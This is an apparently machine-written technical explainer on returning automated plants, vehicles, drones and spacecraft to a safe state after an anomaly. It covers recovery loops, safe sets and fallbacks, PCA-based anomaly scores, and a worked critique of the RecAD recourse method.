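# Using learned models to return an autonomous system to a safe state after an anomaly

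## The parts of a recovery system and what counts as a safe state

Anomaly recovery is the part of control engineering concerned with what an automated machine should do once it starts behaving abnormally. Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant, whether it is a robot, a car, a spacecraft or a chemical works. An anomaly is a departure from the behaviour recorded in normal operation, and a corrective intervention is any action that brings the plant back to a safe state. For decades, human operators chose the action or took it from a list that engineers had written in advance. Researchers now also train models to propose actions, and much of the engineering goes into deciding when to trust their proposals.

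Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018), in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, point out that a robot can behave anomalously many times without failing, and that the resulting false alarms overload its operators and lower their trust in it. NASA (2012), in a draft handbook on fault management, defines an anomaly as the unexpected performance of an intended function and a failure as the unacceptable performance of one. A recovery system therefore has to infer whether the unexpected performance it observes is also unacceptable. Missing a failure can do harm, but so can responding unnecessarily, since a needless shutdown loses a plant production and needless braking puts a car at risk of being hit from behind.

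### The recovery loop

A recovery system runs a loop in which it detects the anomaly, diagnoses its cause, proposes an action, checks the proposal, carries it out, confirms that the plant has recovered, and hands control back. In *Model-Based On-Board Decision Making for Autonomous Aircraft*, Schumann, Mahadevan and colleagues (2019) built most of such a loop for drones and flew it on a real eight-rotor craft, injecting faults to test it. Engineers wrote all its models by hand and nothing in it is learned, which makes the steps easy to see.

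That drone's software detects problems by comparing readings with limits (battery voltage above 16 volts, for instance) and checking timed rules, such as that the craft should settle on a new heading within 5 seconds. It diagnoses them using a table that links each test to the faults that could make it fail. Often several faults fit the evidence equally well. A bad altitude reading, for example, may come from the barometer or the laser altimeter, and the software can order an extra test procedure to tell them apart. It then searches for a flight plan that the damaged drone can still fly. A weak battery rules out steep climbs, and a broken laser altimeter may rule out low flight over rough ground, so the drone might go round a mountain it had planned to cross and land somewhere else. A drone told to "land immediately" may be over a lake or a motorway, and Schumann and colleagues argue that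 such hard-coded procedures fall well short of this approach.

Their search discards unsafe plans as it goes, so proposing and checking are one step. With a learned model, designers usually separate the two by putting a validator, a component that accepts or rejects a proposed intervention, between the model and the plant. In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025), one language-model agent proposes corrective actions, a digital twin (a simulation kept in step with the real plant) tests them, another agent validates the result, and rejected proposals go back for revision. A safety filter checks actions closer to the machinery. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes a filter that is independent of whatever controller is upstream, lets through each action it can verify, and modifies the rest.

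After acting, a recovery system has to determine whether the action worked. NASA separates failure response, which retains or regains the ability to control the plant, from failure recovery, which restores the functions the plant needs for its goals. A spacecraft that has stopped tumbling has completed the response but may be weeks away from recovery. The system also needs a rule for handing control back. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish latched designs, in which a backup controller keeps command until a stated release condition holds, from unlatched designs, which return command as soon as the plant is back in a safe state. Unlatched designs interrupt normal operation less, but when the plant is near the boundary of its safe states, command can switch back and forth between the two controllers.

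Some recovery systems act without diagnosing the anomaly. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the desert. It did not need to determine why the pilot wasn't responding. Skipping diagnosis works when one manoeuvre suits every cause. The Simplex architecture, which backs up an unverified controller with a trusted one, is based on the same idea.

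### Where the loop sits in an automated plant

An industrial plant already has several layers of control before anyone adds a learned model. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) models each layer in a simulation of a hypothetical plant that makes acetone in a heated reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. At the lowest layer, eight regulatory controllers each hold one quantity near its target. One, for example, keeps reactor pressure at 3.0 bar by adjusting the hydrogen vent. The supervisory layer above sets those targets, chooses the production rate and starts standby pumps. Human operators normally do this work, prompted by alarms (22 in the simulation) set to go off before the protective limits are reached. The safety instrumented system is protective equipment, independent of these layers, that shuts a process down when a quantity crosses a fixed limit. The simulated one has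 eleven interlocks, six of which stop the whole plant.

The regulatory controller issues a command, the supervisory layer may alter it, an active interlock overrides both, and the physical condition of the valve or pump determines the result. Vyas and Mercangöz place their language-model agents in the supervisory layer, where they can change targets and switch equipment but cannot move a trip limit or bypass a trip. The agents can therefore act only between the first sign of trouble and the trip. If nobody intervenes in that time, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios end in a plant stop.

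One of the faults shows why the layers need to be independent. The pressure sensor on the reactor starts reading 1.2 bar too low. The regulatory controller relies on this reading, so it throttles the vent and pushes the true pressure towards 4.2 bar, past the 4.0 bar at which an interlock cuts the heating and opens the vents. An operator or agent who compared the pressure reading with other evidence might find the bad sensor before the interlock trips. The interlock works either way, because the simulation feeds it the true pressure. Real protective sensors also fail, so the simulation somewhat overstates how reliable this layer is. The simulation is more realistic about valves. Another fault leaves the hydrogen vent unable to open beyond 20%, and then the interlock can command it fully open without releasing any more gas.

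### Safe set, recovery region and fallback

The loop aims to bring the plant to a safe state, meaning one where the plant is breaking no limit and will not break one later. Hobbs and colleagues show why the second condition matters with the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has hit nothing yet but is certain to. They call the states that break no limit the constraint set. Their "safe set" is a part of the constraint set that is also forward invariant, which means that a plant that starts inside it stays inside it for all later time.

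A safe set contains the states in which the plant breaks no safety limit and from which some available action keeps it within those limits. The set depends on which actions are available, so it shrinks if a car's brakes weaken, even when the car has not moved. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses "safe set" for what Hobbs and colleagues call the constraint set, which can mislead a reader who moves from one paper to the other.

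Computing the whole safe set is often intractable for a plant with many state variables. Engineers get round this by finding a small part of it in which the plant can plainly remain, the recovery region, and preparing a fallback that leads there. A fallback is an action or controller made ready in advance for use when normal control can no longer be trusted. Kim and colleagues make the relation exact. Write C for the states that break no limit and S₀ for a recovery region that the plant never leaves while the fallback is running. A state x is recoverable within time T if the fallback, started at x,

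- keeps the plant in C at every moment from 0 to T, and
- has brought it into S₀ at time T.

This test can show that the plant will stay safe for all future time by simulating only T seconds, because a plant that has reached S₀ stays there. The result depends on the fallback, so a state that fails the test may still be recoverable by another manoeuvre. It also depends on the accuracy of the prediction, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a simulated recovery can become more sensitive to noise the longer it runs.

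The recovery region depends on the machine. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs airspeed to stay up, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle in which it can loiter. For a spacecraft, they suggest a set of safe orbits. Loitering burns fuel, so the circle is a recovery region only until the aircraft's fuel runs low. For a drone, *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) uses the set of states with zero altitude and zero velocity, which the drone holds by doing nothing. The paper also requires the fallback to use only measurements that are still reliable. A drone that can no longer rely on its camera can stay on the ground indefinitely, but it may not be able to hover over one spot.

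Regulators have mostly treated stopping as the goal for road vehicles, but the safety of a stop also depends on where it happens. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as first adopted, defined a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. ISO's standard 23793-1 (2024) separates stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises guidance proposed for the UN rules on automated driving, lists stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible end states. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body, notes that the regulation does not define an "unsafe stop location" or require a report when a vehicle stops in one. A car can stay on the shoulder,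 but if it stops in a live lane, its safety depends on every driver behind it noticing in time. Robotaxis stopped in live lanes have also blocked emergency vehicles.

Switching everything off in a reactor can be dangerous. Fission products in a nuclear core keep giving off heat after the chain reaction ends, so the core still needs cooling. The trips that Vyas and Mercangöz simulate for their chemical reactor also turn some things off and others on. One cuts the heating and turns on emergency cooling when the reactor reaches 348 K. Another shuts off feed and steam but fully opens the cooling water when pressure in the distillation column is high. The trip at the first reactor-pressure limit leaves the fresh feed running because the feed and the reaction it sustains absorb heat. These limits come from a benchmark, not a formal hazard study, but in real plants too, maintaining a safe state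 can require pumps, power and working valves.

### What a second of delay costs

Braking makes the cost of time easy to calculate. A vehicle at speed v that brakes at a constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 5 m/s², that is 40 m. Detection, diagnosis and checking take time too, and the vehicle covers ground at full speed meanwhile. With a total delay of τ seconds and a free distance d ahead, the vehicle can stop in time only if

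vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

A delay of 1 s raises the distance needed from 40 m to 60 m, and a delay of 2 s raises it to 80 m, so the safe set shrinks as the delay grows. With no delay and a deceleration of 1, the condition becomes v² ≤ 2d, the boundary that Hobbs and colleagues derive for the largest safe set of a car approaching a wall.

| Delay | Distance needed from 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² | Same, with brakes at half strength | Highest speed from which the car can stop within 60 m, full brakes |
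|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | 80 m | 24.5 m/s |
| 1 s | 60 m | 100 m | 20 m/s |
| 2 s | 80 m | 120 m | 16.5 m/s |

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the obstacle is 60 m away. If the car brakes immediately, it stops 20 m short of the obstacle. A 2 s delay leaves it only 20 m to brake, and it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s.

As the third column shows, a fault that halves the braking force adds as much stopping distance at this speed as two seconds of delay. Software that still assumes full brakes will treat some states as recoverable when they no longer are. Diagnosing the fault would correct that mistake, but the vehicle travels 20 m during each second of diagnosis. No general rule determines how long to spend on it. The loop has to reach a working intervention within what NASA calls the "time to criticality", which is the time a failure takes to spread from its origin to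 an effect that irrevocably compromises an objective of the system.

Published systems handle delay very differently. The drone software of Schumann and colleagues receives an updated health report every two seconds, which is often enough for choosing a landing site but far too slow for avoiding a wall. Vyas and Mercangöz pause the simulated plant while their agents compute a response, so their recovery figures leave out the effects of delay, as they acknowledge.

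### Safe mode, fault-tolerant control and the unlisted fault

Spacecraft have had a safe mode for decades. A craft enters it when onboard software detects a predefined condition, such as a failed component or a long silence from the ground. It then switches off nonessential equipment, turns its solar panels to the Sun and listens for commands. NASA describes this as a change of goal, in which the craft gives up some of the mission's aims to preserve itself. According to *Space AI* (2025), a craft in orbit usually isolates the suspect component, moves to a configuration known to be safe, and then keeps essential functions running until ground teams have verified the situation.

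Safe mode helps only if the spacecraft can survive in it. Mars Global Surveyor entered safe mode in November 2006 with the wrong orientation to the Sun, its batteries overheated, and the mission ended. Some operations also can't be interrupted to enter safe mode. Cassini's controllers suppressed safe mode while the probe entered orbit around Saturn, because most of the mission would have been lost after a critical failure then, whatever the software did. For such events, NASA usually wants a fail-operational response, which keeps the function running through the fault, rather than a fail-safe one.

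Fault-tolerant control developed to keep a system operating after a fault. Its methods detect the fault, work out which component has failed and then change the controller. Fault accommodation adjusts the controller's internal settings but keeps the same sensors and actuators. Control reconfiguration rebuilds the control loop, for example by steering with the control surfaces that still move. These methods work best with a model of the faulty plant, which someone has to supply. *AI Space Cortex* (2025) summarises a fault recovery scheme for JAXA's rover on the Martian moon Phobos, which corrects mobility faults without help from the ground and relies on an exhaustive failure analysis. Schumann and colleagues use a diagnostic method whose table can relate hundreds of tests to thousands of failure modes. If nobody has entered a fault in the table, the planner has no record of what that fault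 rules out.

The older methods also try to cover faults that nobody listed. NASA asks for a "safety net" that catches what the failure lists missed, and it wants safe mode to handle a loss of power or attitude even when nobody can think of a fault that would cause it. The net reacts to symptoms and gives every unforeseen cause much the same response. That suits a spacecraft that can wait a day or a week for instructions better than it suits a car in a tunnel. The older methods lack a response fitted to the particular unlisted fault, and sometimes there is no broken part to list. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a robot built for flat floors that ends up on a slope, where every component works but the assumptions behind "normal" no longer hold.

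Learned models are attractive here because they can generalise from data, whereas a lookup table covers only the faults listed in it. They can still fail on data unlike their training data (out-of-distribution data). *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) reviews attitude controllers that cope with damaged actuators, some of which were trained on simulated kinds of damage. Those kinds of damage are still a list of faults, though the controllers use it more flexibly than a table would. One of the reviewed controllers switches to a conventional control law when its stability criteria are not met.

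Recovery systems use three kinds of learned model, which differ in what they predict. A model of normal behaviour learns from fault-free data what the readings should be. The one in *OperAItor* uses 3,040 samples of 42 quantities from simulated normal operation and flags readings that break the usual pattern among them. It needs no examples of faults, so it can detect faults that nobody anticipated. Because it predicts readings and not the effects of actions, it can indicate what the readings should be but not which valve would restore them.

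A dynamics model predicts how the plant's state changes after a given action. The braking formula is a very small dynamics model, with only one number, a, to estimate. When the physics is too complicated to write down, engineers train larger models on recorded or simulated motion. Software can use such a model to compare actions before trying any, or to train a recovery policy, a rule that maps the current state directly to an action leading back to safety. But an anomaly may have changed the dynamics the model learned, as the weakened brakes did.

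Models of text and images, including large language models, are first trained on general material rather than one plant's records. They can read an alarm list, an operating procedure or a camera picture, and use knowledge that no sensor log contains, such as that a level crossing is a bad place to stop. This general training does not tie their answers to a particular plant's limits. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that an agent may identify the fault correctly and still recommend an action that makes the plant trip sooner.

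## Learning normal behaviour and calculating what would restore it

A model of normal behaviour can help with recovery in two ways. Software can use it to compute an anomaly score, which rises as the system's readings move away from the pattern in fault-free data. Software can also use the model to search for a change that would lower the score. Chemical plants have relied on anomaly scores for decades. Searching for a corrective change is much newer, and it depends on assumptions about cause and effect that detection does not need.

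### Scoring a sample with T² and Q

Sensors in a plant provide much of the same information. When a distillation column heats up, the temperatures on all its trays rise together, so ten thermometers provide far less information than ten independent sensors would. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which normal readings vary most, such as "all trays hotter", and describes each new sample by how far it lies along each.

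The software first standardises each reading by subtracting its normal mean and dividing by its normal standard deviation, which gives a vector z. Let tᵢ be the position of z along the i-th direction that the model keeps, vᵢ the variance of normal data along that direction, and ẑ the sample rebuilt from those directions alone. Then

T² = Σ tᵢ²/vᵢ and Q = ‖z − ẑ‖².

T² is large when the plant has moved unusually far along a familiar direction, and Q is large when the readings no longer move together in the usual way. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) describes T² as a monitor of variation within known operating bounds and Q as an indicator of new events that break the modelled correlations.

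If two sensors' standardised readings have a correlation of 0.9, their variance is 1.9 along the direction in which they rise and fall together, and 0.1 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. For a model that keeps only the first direction, T² is 8/1.9, or about 4.2, and Q is zero when both sensors read two standard deviations high. When one sensor reads one standard deviation high and the other reads one standard deviation low, T² is zero and Q is 2, which is twenty times its normal average. Separate limits on the two sensors would miss the second case because neither reading is unusual by itself.

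Vyas and Mercangöz apply both statistics to their simulated acetone plant. The model has 42 inputs, 34 measurements and eight outputs from the regulatory controllers, and keeps 23 directions that account for 95.6% of the variance. The controller outputs are useful because a controller can hide a fault by adjusting its output further and further to keep its measurement on target. In one test, the reactor's pressure sensor began to read low at minute 15. Q rose almost at once because the pressure reading was no longer consistent with the others. The larger rise in T² came only at about minute 47, after the controller had responded to the false reading and changed the plant's actual operating conditions.

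Each statistic is a sum with one term per reading, so software can rank the readings by how much they contribute. The ranking is only a clue to the cause. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns of a "symptom-as-cause" trap in methods that rank by size of deviation, because the reading that deviates most may be well downstream of the fault. In the acetone plant, a rule-based diagnoser combined these rankings with alarms, pump failures and saturated controllers. It ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios and in the top three in all 20.

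### Forecast residuals, and where to put the threshold

In this form, both statistics score each sample independently of earlier ones. A forecasting model instead provides a residual, the difference between a reading and the value the model predicted from the recent past. Müller, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *CyPhERS*, tested this on data from a laboratory system that pumps water around eight tanks. They trained a separate forecaster for each tank's level and included progress through the filling cycle as an input, so that they could detect levels that are normal in general but wrong for that stage of the cycle. Their score averages the absolute residual over the last ten one-second readings, so that a single noisy value does not raise an alarm. It can miss slow faults, because a forecaster that starts from recent readings can follow a gradual drift and keep the residual small throughout.

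The threshold for a score is usually a quantile of the score on normal data, such as the 99th percentile, which 99% of normal samples stay below. Engineers can derive it from theory or read it directly off the data. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) uses theory, taking the limit for T² from the F distribution and the limit for Q from the chi-squared distribution. Vyas and Mercangöz calculate both theoretical and empirical limits and keep the larger. Their two limits for Q are close, at 4.78 in theory and 5.07 in the data. For T², the theoretical limit is 42.1 and the empirical limit is 67.9, because the training runs include disturbances that don't follow the bell curve the theory assumes. The theoretical T² limit would have flagged more than 1% of the plant's own normal samples.

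A 99th-percentile limit would produce about 29 false crossings a day for each statistic, because the simulated plant produces a sample every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. Vyas and Mercangöz therefore confirm a fault only after three crossings in a row. If successive samples were independent, that would cut false alarms to about one a year for each statistic. Successive samples resemble each other, so the true rate is higher, but the rule still removes most false alarms. It adds at least a minute to detection, and a slowly failing valve took much longer to confirm.

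The choice of data matters as much as the percentage. A model usually fits its training samples better than new ones, so a quantile computed on them tends to be too low. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) avoids this by fitting the model on one part of the normal data and setting the limits on another. Vyas and Mercangöz use the training data for both, and only about 30 of their 3,040 samples lie above the 99th percentile, which is few for setting a limit. Instead of using a quantile, Müller and colleagues multiply the largest averaged residual in a normal test run by a chosen factor. A factor of 1 or more gives no false alarms on that run, but because the threshold depends on a single value, one unnoticed glitch in the run would make the detector less sensitive.

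### Recourse as a change to the external shock

Algorithmic recourse means computing the smallest change that would reverse a model's decision. The idea comes from research on automated decisions about people, where a refused loan applicant might learn how much less debt would have led to approval. *Algorithmic Recourse in Abnormal Multivariate Time Series* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to anomalies. The paper's method, RecAD, takes a stretch of readings that a detector has flagged and computes an action that should return the detector's score to normal.

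RecAD starts from an autoregressive model, which predicts each reading from the recent past of all of them:

xₜ = g₁(xₜ₋₁)·xₜ₋₁ + … + g_K(xₜ₋K)·xₜ₋K + uₜ.

Here xₜ is the vector of readings at time t. Each g is a neural network that outputs a table of coefficients, so the strength of a link between two readings can vary with the state of the system. The remainder uₜ is the external shock, or whatever reached the system from outside at time t. Han and colleagues train the model on normal data and treat its links as causal in the economist Clive Granger's sense, where one series causes another if its past helps predict the other's future.

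They then assume that an anomaly is an abnormal shock and that the rules linking the readings still hold. The action θ is an addition to the shock, so uₜ becomes uₜ + θ and the reading at time t becomes xₜ + θ. To find out what would have followed, RecAD goes through the later time steps one by one:

1. **Abduction.** Subtract the model's prediction from the reading that actually occurred. The difference is the shock at that step, which would have arrived whatever anyone did.
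2. **Prediction.** Run the model again from the altered past and add the same shock back.

A further neural network proposes θ from two inputs, the window of readings before the anomaly and the gap between the abnormal reading and its forecast. Training adjusts this network to reduce the loss

Σ max(s − c, 0) + λ‖θ‖,

where s is the anomaly score at each step of the altered series, c is the threshold, and ‖θ‖ is the size of the action. The first term is zero once every step scores as normal. The second makes large actions expensive, and λ sets how expensive.

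Han and colleagues derive the penalty on the size of a correction by assuming that an alternative shock becomes less probable the further it lies from the real one, so the smallest correction is also the most plausible account of what went wrong. That is reasonable for an explanation, but an operator cares about which changes are easy to make, and a small change to one reading may be much harder than a large change to another. The method allows a different weight for each reading, but the experiments set every weight to 1.

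### A worked example with two variables

Suppose a plant has two readings that follow

x1(t) = 0.8·x1(t−1) + u1(t)
x2(t) = 0.5·x2(t−1) + 0.4·x1(t−1) + u2(t),

and that "normal" means every value lies within ±1. The plant is at rest, with both readings at zero, when a shock of u1 = 5 arrives at step 0. Left alone, x1 takes until step 8 to return within its limit. Because x1 feeds into x2, x2 goes out of range as well and stays there until step 9.

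The smallest correction is θ = −4, applied to x1 at step 0, which reduces the shock from 5 to 1. At step 1, the actual reading of 4 equals the model's prediction, 0.8 × 5 = 4, so abduction gives a new shock of 0. Prediction then gives a corrected value of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the actual reading had been 4.1, abduction would have given a shock of 0.1, and the corrected value would be 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9.

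| Step | No action: x1, x2 | θ = −4 at step 0: x1, x2 | θ = −3 at step 1: x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 0 | 1, 0 | 5, 0 |
| 1 | 4, 2 | 0.8, 0.4 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3.2, 2.6 | 0.64, 0.52 | 0.8, 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.56, 2.58 | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.64, 1.02 |
| 4 | 2.05, 2.31 | 0.41, 0.46 | 0.51, 0.77 |

The correction leaves x1 at exactly 1, on the limit, and the loss function guarantees this. Let the score at each step be the largest absolute value among the readings, and count step 0 and the step after it, as in RecAD's experiments. For an action θ = −a, the loss is

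max(4 − a, 0) + max(3 − 0.8a, 0) + λa.

For λ between 0 and 1, the minimum is at a = 4. Beyond that point the first two terms are zero, so a larger correction only increases the total. For λ between 1 and 1.8, the minimum is at a = 3.75, which leaves x1 at 1.25 and still abnormal. Above 1.8, the minimum is at a = 0, meaning no correction. Han and colleagues saw the same trade-off on their synthetic data, where a higher λ gave smaller actions and fewer successful corrections.

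The smallest correction therefore leaves no safety margin. If the action falls 5% short, x1 ends up at 1.2, still out of range. Even if the action works perfectly, a new shock of just over 0.2 at the next step pushes x1 out again. An engineer can add a margin by tightening the target to ±0.8. This takes an action of −4.2, and x1 then stays in range after a shock of up to 0.36 at the next step. The right margin depends on the size of ordinary disturbances and on the model's errors, which the loss doesn't include.

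The last column of the table shows a separate difficulty. RecAD's action takes effect at the same instant as the shock, in effect retroactively, but a real recovery system can respond only after it detects the reading of 5. If it acts one step later, x1 needs a correction of only −3, but by then the disturbance has reached x2, which stays out of range for three steps. Restoring both readings at step 1 would take a second action, −1 on x2.

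### How well RecAD's corrections worked

Han and colleagues tested RecAD on two simulated datasets and one real one. The first simulation has four readings linked by linear equations similar to those above. The second is a prairie ecosystem with ten prey species and ten predator species, whose numbers follow the Lotka–Volterra equations of population biology. The real dataset, MSDS, records ten readings, such as processor and memory use, from a cluster of servers running cloud software. In its test data, 5.37% of the steps are abnormal.

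They compared RecAD with four forecasters: a simple neural network (MLP), a recurrent network that carries a memory of earlier readings (LSTM), a linear autoregression (VAR), and RecAD's own autoregressive model (GVAR) used as a plain forecaster. Each forecaster corrects an abnormal reading by replacing it with the forecast. In the two-variable example, a perfect forecaster would therefore choose θ = −5, which returns x1 to the middle of its range. This correction is larger than RecAD's −4, and RecAD's cost function penalises the extra change without giving credit for the added margin.

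The main measure is the flipping ratio, the share of detected abnormal steps that the detector rates as normal after the correction.

| Dataset and type of anomaly | RecAD | LSTM | Range of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single shock | 0.901 | 0.807 | 0.676–0.778 |
| Linear, sequence of shocks | 0.944 | 0.878 | 0.765–0.867 |
| Linear, altered equations | 0.919 | 0.903 | 0.782–0.884 |
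| Prairie, single shock | 0.915 | 0.893 | 0.493–0.741 |
| Prairie, sequence of shocks | 0.972 | 0.889 | 0.504–0.688 |
| Prairie, altered equations | 0.970 | 0.890 | 0.488–0.665 |
| MSDS (real servers) | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.687–0.712 |

RecAD comes first in every row, but on the real data it leads the LSTM by only 0.011, and the LSTM's result had a standard deviation of 0.211 over ten runs. Han and colleagues describe RecAD's ratio on MSDS as much higher than all the baselines, but it is much higher than only three of them. The average cost of the actions was also nearly identical, at 6.75 for RecAD and 6.80 for the LSTM. RecAD's results varied less between runs, and it clearly beat its own causal model used as a plain forecaster (0.712), so planning for the next step seems to help. Because the LSTM has no causal model, there is only weak evidence that this task requires one on real data.

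A more basic problem with the MSDS figure is that nobody freed any memory or processor time on the servers, so there was no record of what the corrections would have done. Han and colleagues instead computed the aftermath with GVAR and the abduction and prediction steps, which RecAD also trains on. If GVAR has a causal link wrong, RecAD will recommend an action that exploits the error, and the test will count it as a success. This is less of a problem for the simulated datasets because their true equations are available. The training loss and the final count also use the same detector, and the ratio leaves out the anomalies that the detector missed.

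### Normal readings in an unsafe plant

*ASTRO* (2026) describes a detector for attacks and faults in industrial control systems. The detector shows operators the smallest change to a sequence of readings that would switch its verdict to "Normal". A caption in the paper presents this as the "minimal systemic changes required to restore safe operation", which treats a normal verdict as equivalent to a safe plant.

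In the acetone plant with the biased pressure sensor, the change that makes the data look normal differs from the action that would make the plant safe. The sensor reads low, so the smallest correction to the data is to raise the pressure reading. An operator who takes this as an instruction to raise the pressure itself will do what the controller, acting on the false reading, is already doing. The reading will return to normal, but the true pressure will go past the protective limit.

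The opposite error, flagging a safe state as anomalous, is just as much of a problem for recovery because many safe states are abnormal. A drone sitting in a field and a car stopped on the shoulder produce data very unlike those from normal flight or driving. Vyas and Mercangöz trained their detector on steady operation at full, 85% and 70% throughput, so it would probably flag a deliberate cut to half throughput as an anomaly, even if that were the right response to a failing condenser. A search for the nearest normal state therefore excludes most of the recovery regions that engineers design fallbacks to reach.

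Unusual errors aren't always dangerous. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) studies a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s. A neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the runway's centreline, and a simple controller steers by those estimates. For a fine grid of positions and headings, the researchers computed whether the aircraft would leave the runway within eight seconds under this controller. In some states the aircraft stayed on the runway even though the network's estimate was badly wrong, while in others a small error was enough to take it off. Changing the error threshold did not fix this mismatch between error size and danger. Checking for disagreement among five separately trained networks did not fix it either, because the networks were sometimes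 confidently wrong and sometimes disagreed where there was no danger.

They therefore trained a detector on images labelled by whether the aircraft would go on to leave the runway. They rendered 240,000 such images in a flight simulator, covering three airports, two times of day and two kinds of weather. At a new time of day and at two new airports, the detector caught between 90% and 97% of the images that led to failure. It had learned, for instance, that a view close to the runway's edge is dangerous by day but harmless at night, when the runway lights help the steering network. It did poorly on a runway with yellow lines, which none of the training runways had.

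The aircraft slows by 0.01 m/s for each image this detector flags. The share of starting states that end off the runway fell from 25.75% to 18.24%. The gentle braking may be one reason it didn't fall further. The system processed 25 images a second, so a full stop from 5 m/s would take 20 seconds and 50 m. This kind of detector also lacks the main advantage of a model of normal behaviour, because someone has to simulate the failures before the software can learn to recognise them.

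### Corrections that nobody can carry out

RecAD can recommend a change to any reading, even if no one can make that change. In one case study on the server data, it recommends lowering processor usage on one machine by 6.7 and then memory usage by 13.39. No command does that directly. An administrator could stop a program or move work to another machine, but either would also change other readings. On the simulated prairie, it recommends removing 100,100 hares, 9,300 foxes and 7,500 wolves in a single time step.

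In the acetone plant, too, sensors can measure more than operators can change. Vyas and Mercangöz list 40 properties of the plant that can be observed and 11 that its equipment can act on. For instance, no supervisory command changes the temperature of one tray alone. A fault can also disable an actuator, as when the hydrogen vent cannot open properly.

Suppose the plant's only valve in the two-variable example affects x2 but not x1. The calculated θ = −4 is then of no use, and x1 returns to normal at step 8 whatever the operator does. A better formulation would search over commands within their limits and penalise the size of the command rather than the size of the change in the readings. It would need a model of how each command affects each reading.

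*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026) takes this approach to finding faults in control software. Its tool, DeCaF, starts from a failed test and looks for nearby inputs that would have passed. It changes only real inputs, such as a car's throttle and brake, and runs the system under test on the changed inputs. In one example, the failure disappears if the throttle stays at or below 54.5 early in the run and at or below 59.3 later, with braking of at least 212.3 in between. An engineer can act on this result. However, DeCaF relies on rerunning tests during debugging, which is not possible for a plant in the middle of an anomaly. Methods for live use are less advanced. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey, still lists recourse through a series of actions over time as future research.

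Much of the recent work on physical systems helps identify the cause of an anomaly but leaves people to work out the remedy. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) computes what an industrial signal should have looked like. In one case, a signal had gone flat when it should have moved with its neighbour, so an engineer could conclude that the sensor was broken. The calculation does not include the remedy, which is to replace the sensor. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) looks for the smallest change to the readings that would make a detected fault look like a different type, such as a leak instead of a bad sensor, but cannot guarantee that the changed readings are physically plausible.

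Tao, Huang and Xiao (2026), in *MATERO-RCA*, come closer to repair. Their method uses a diagram of which signals influence which to search for a small set of causes, and generates repaired versions of the affected signals for each candidate set. It keeps the set whose repaired signals clear the alarms and fit the learned relations best, with a penalty for each extra cause. It considers both causes that distort only the recorded signal, such as a faulty sensor, and physical changes that spread to other parts of the plant. The pressure-sensor example needed this distinction, because a recovery system should stop relying on a bad sensor but should move the plant only if the plant itself has changed. Tao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on simulated and real industrial data. However, the method still aims for what they call "model-defined normal operation", and it identifies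 causes without choosing which valve to move.

Broken equipment is a further difficulty because it changes the rules that RecAD treats as fixed. Suppose that in the example there is no external shock after step 0, but a fault has changed the coefficient 0.8 to 1.1, so that x1 grows by itself. The reading of 5 becomes 5.5 at the next step. The normal model predicts 4, so abduction attributes the extra 1.5 to a new shock. RecAD then predicts that a plant corrected to 1 would go to 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3, when the true value would be 1.1. Its further correction would be −1.3, although −0.1 is enough, and the faulty plant would need some correction at every later step. Han and colleagues describe such faults as an extra term in the shock, and the table shows that repeated corrections still flip most of them in simulation. They leave the question of what recourse means for these faults to later work.

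*Root cause analysis via difference graph discovery from linear time-series data* (Ruer, Loranchet and colleagues, 2026) looks for the altered rule itself by comparing the causal coefficients in normal data with those in data from the anomaly and reporting which ones have changed. The paper demonstrates the method on IT and intensive-care monitoring data. This method would reveal the change from 0.8 to 1.1, but only after the fault has produced enough readings to estimate the new coefficient, and the plant may trip before then.

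### What logged data can and cannot reveal about an action

Detection only requires predicting what will happen when a valve is observed to be 69% open. Recourse requires predicting what will happen if someone sets it to 69%. These are different problems because an observed position is evidence about everything that led to it, and that evidence is lost when someone sets the position. Plant records are a poor source for the predictions recourse requires because feedback controllers were operating the valves while the data were collected.

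A disturbance test on the acetone plant shows why. When the cooling water became 3 K warmer, the controller opened the cooling valve from about 60% to 69%, and the pressure in the distillation column never moved by more than 0.011 bar. The valve movement kept the pressure steady, but because the pressure barely changed, the log looks as if the valve had little effect on it.

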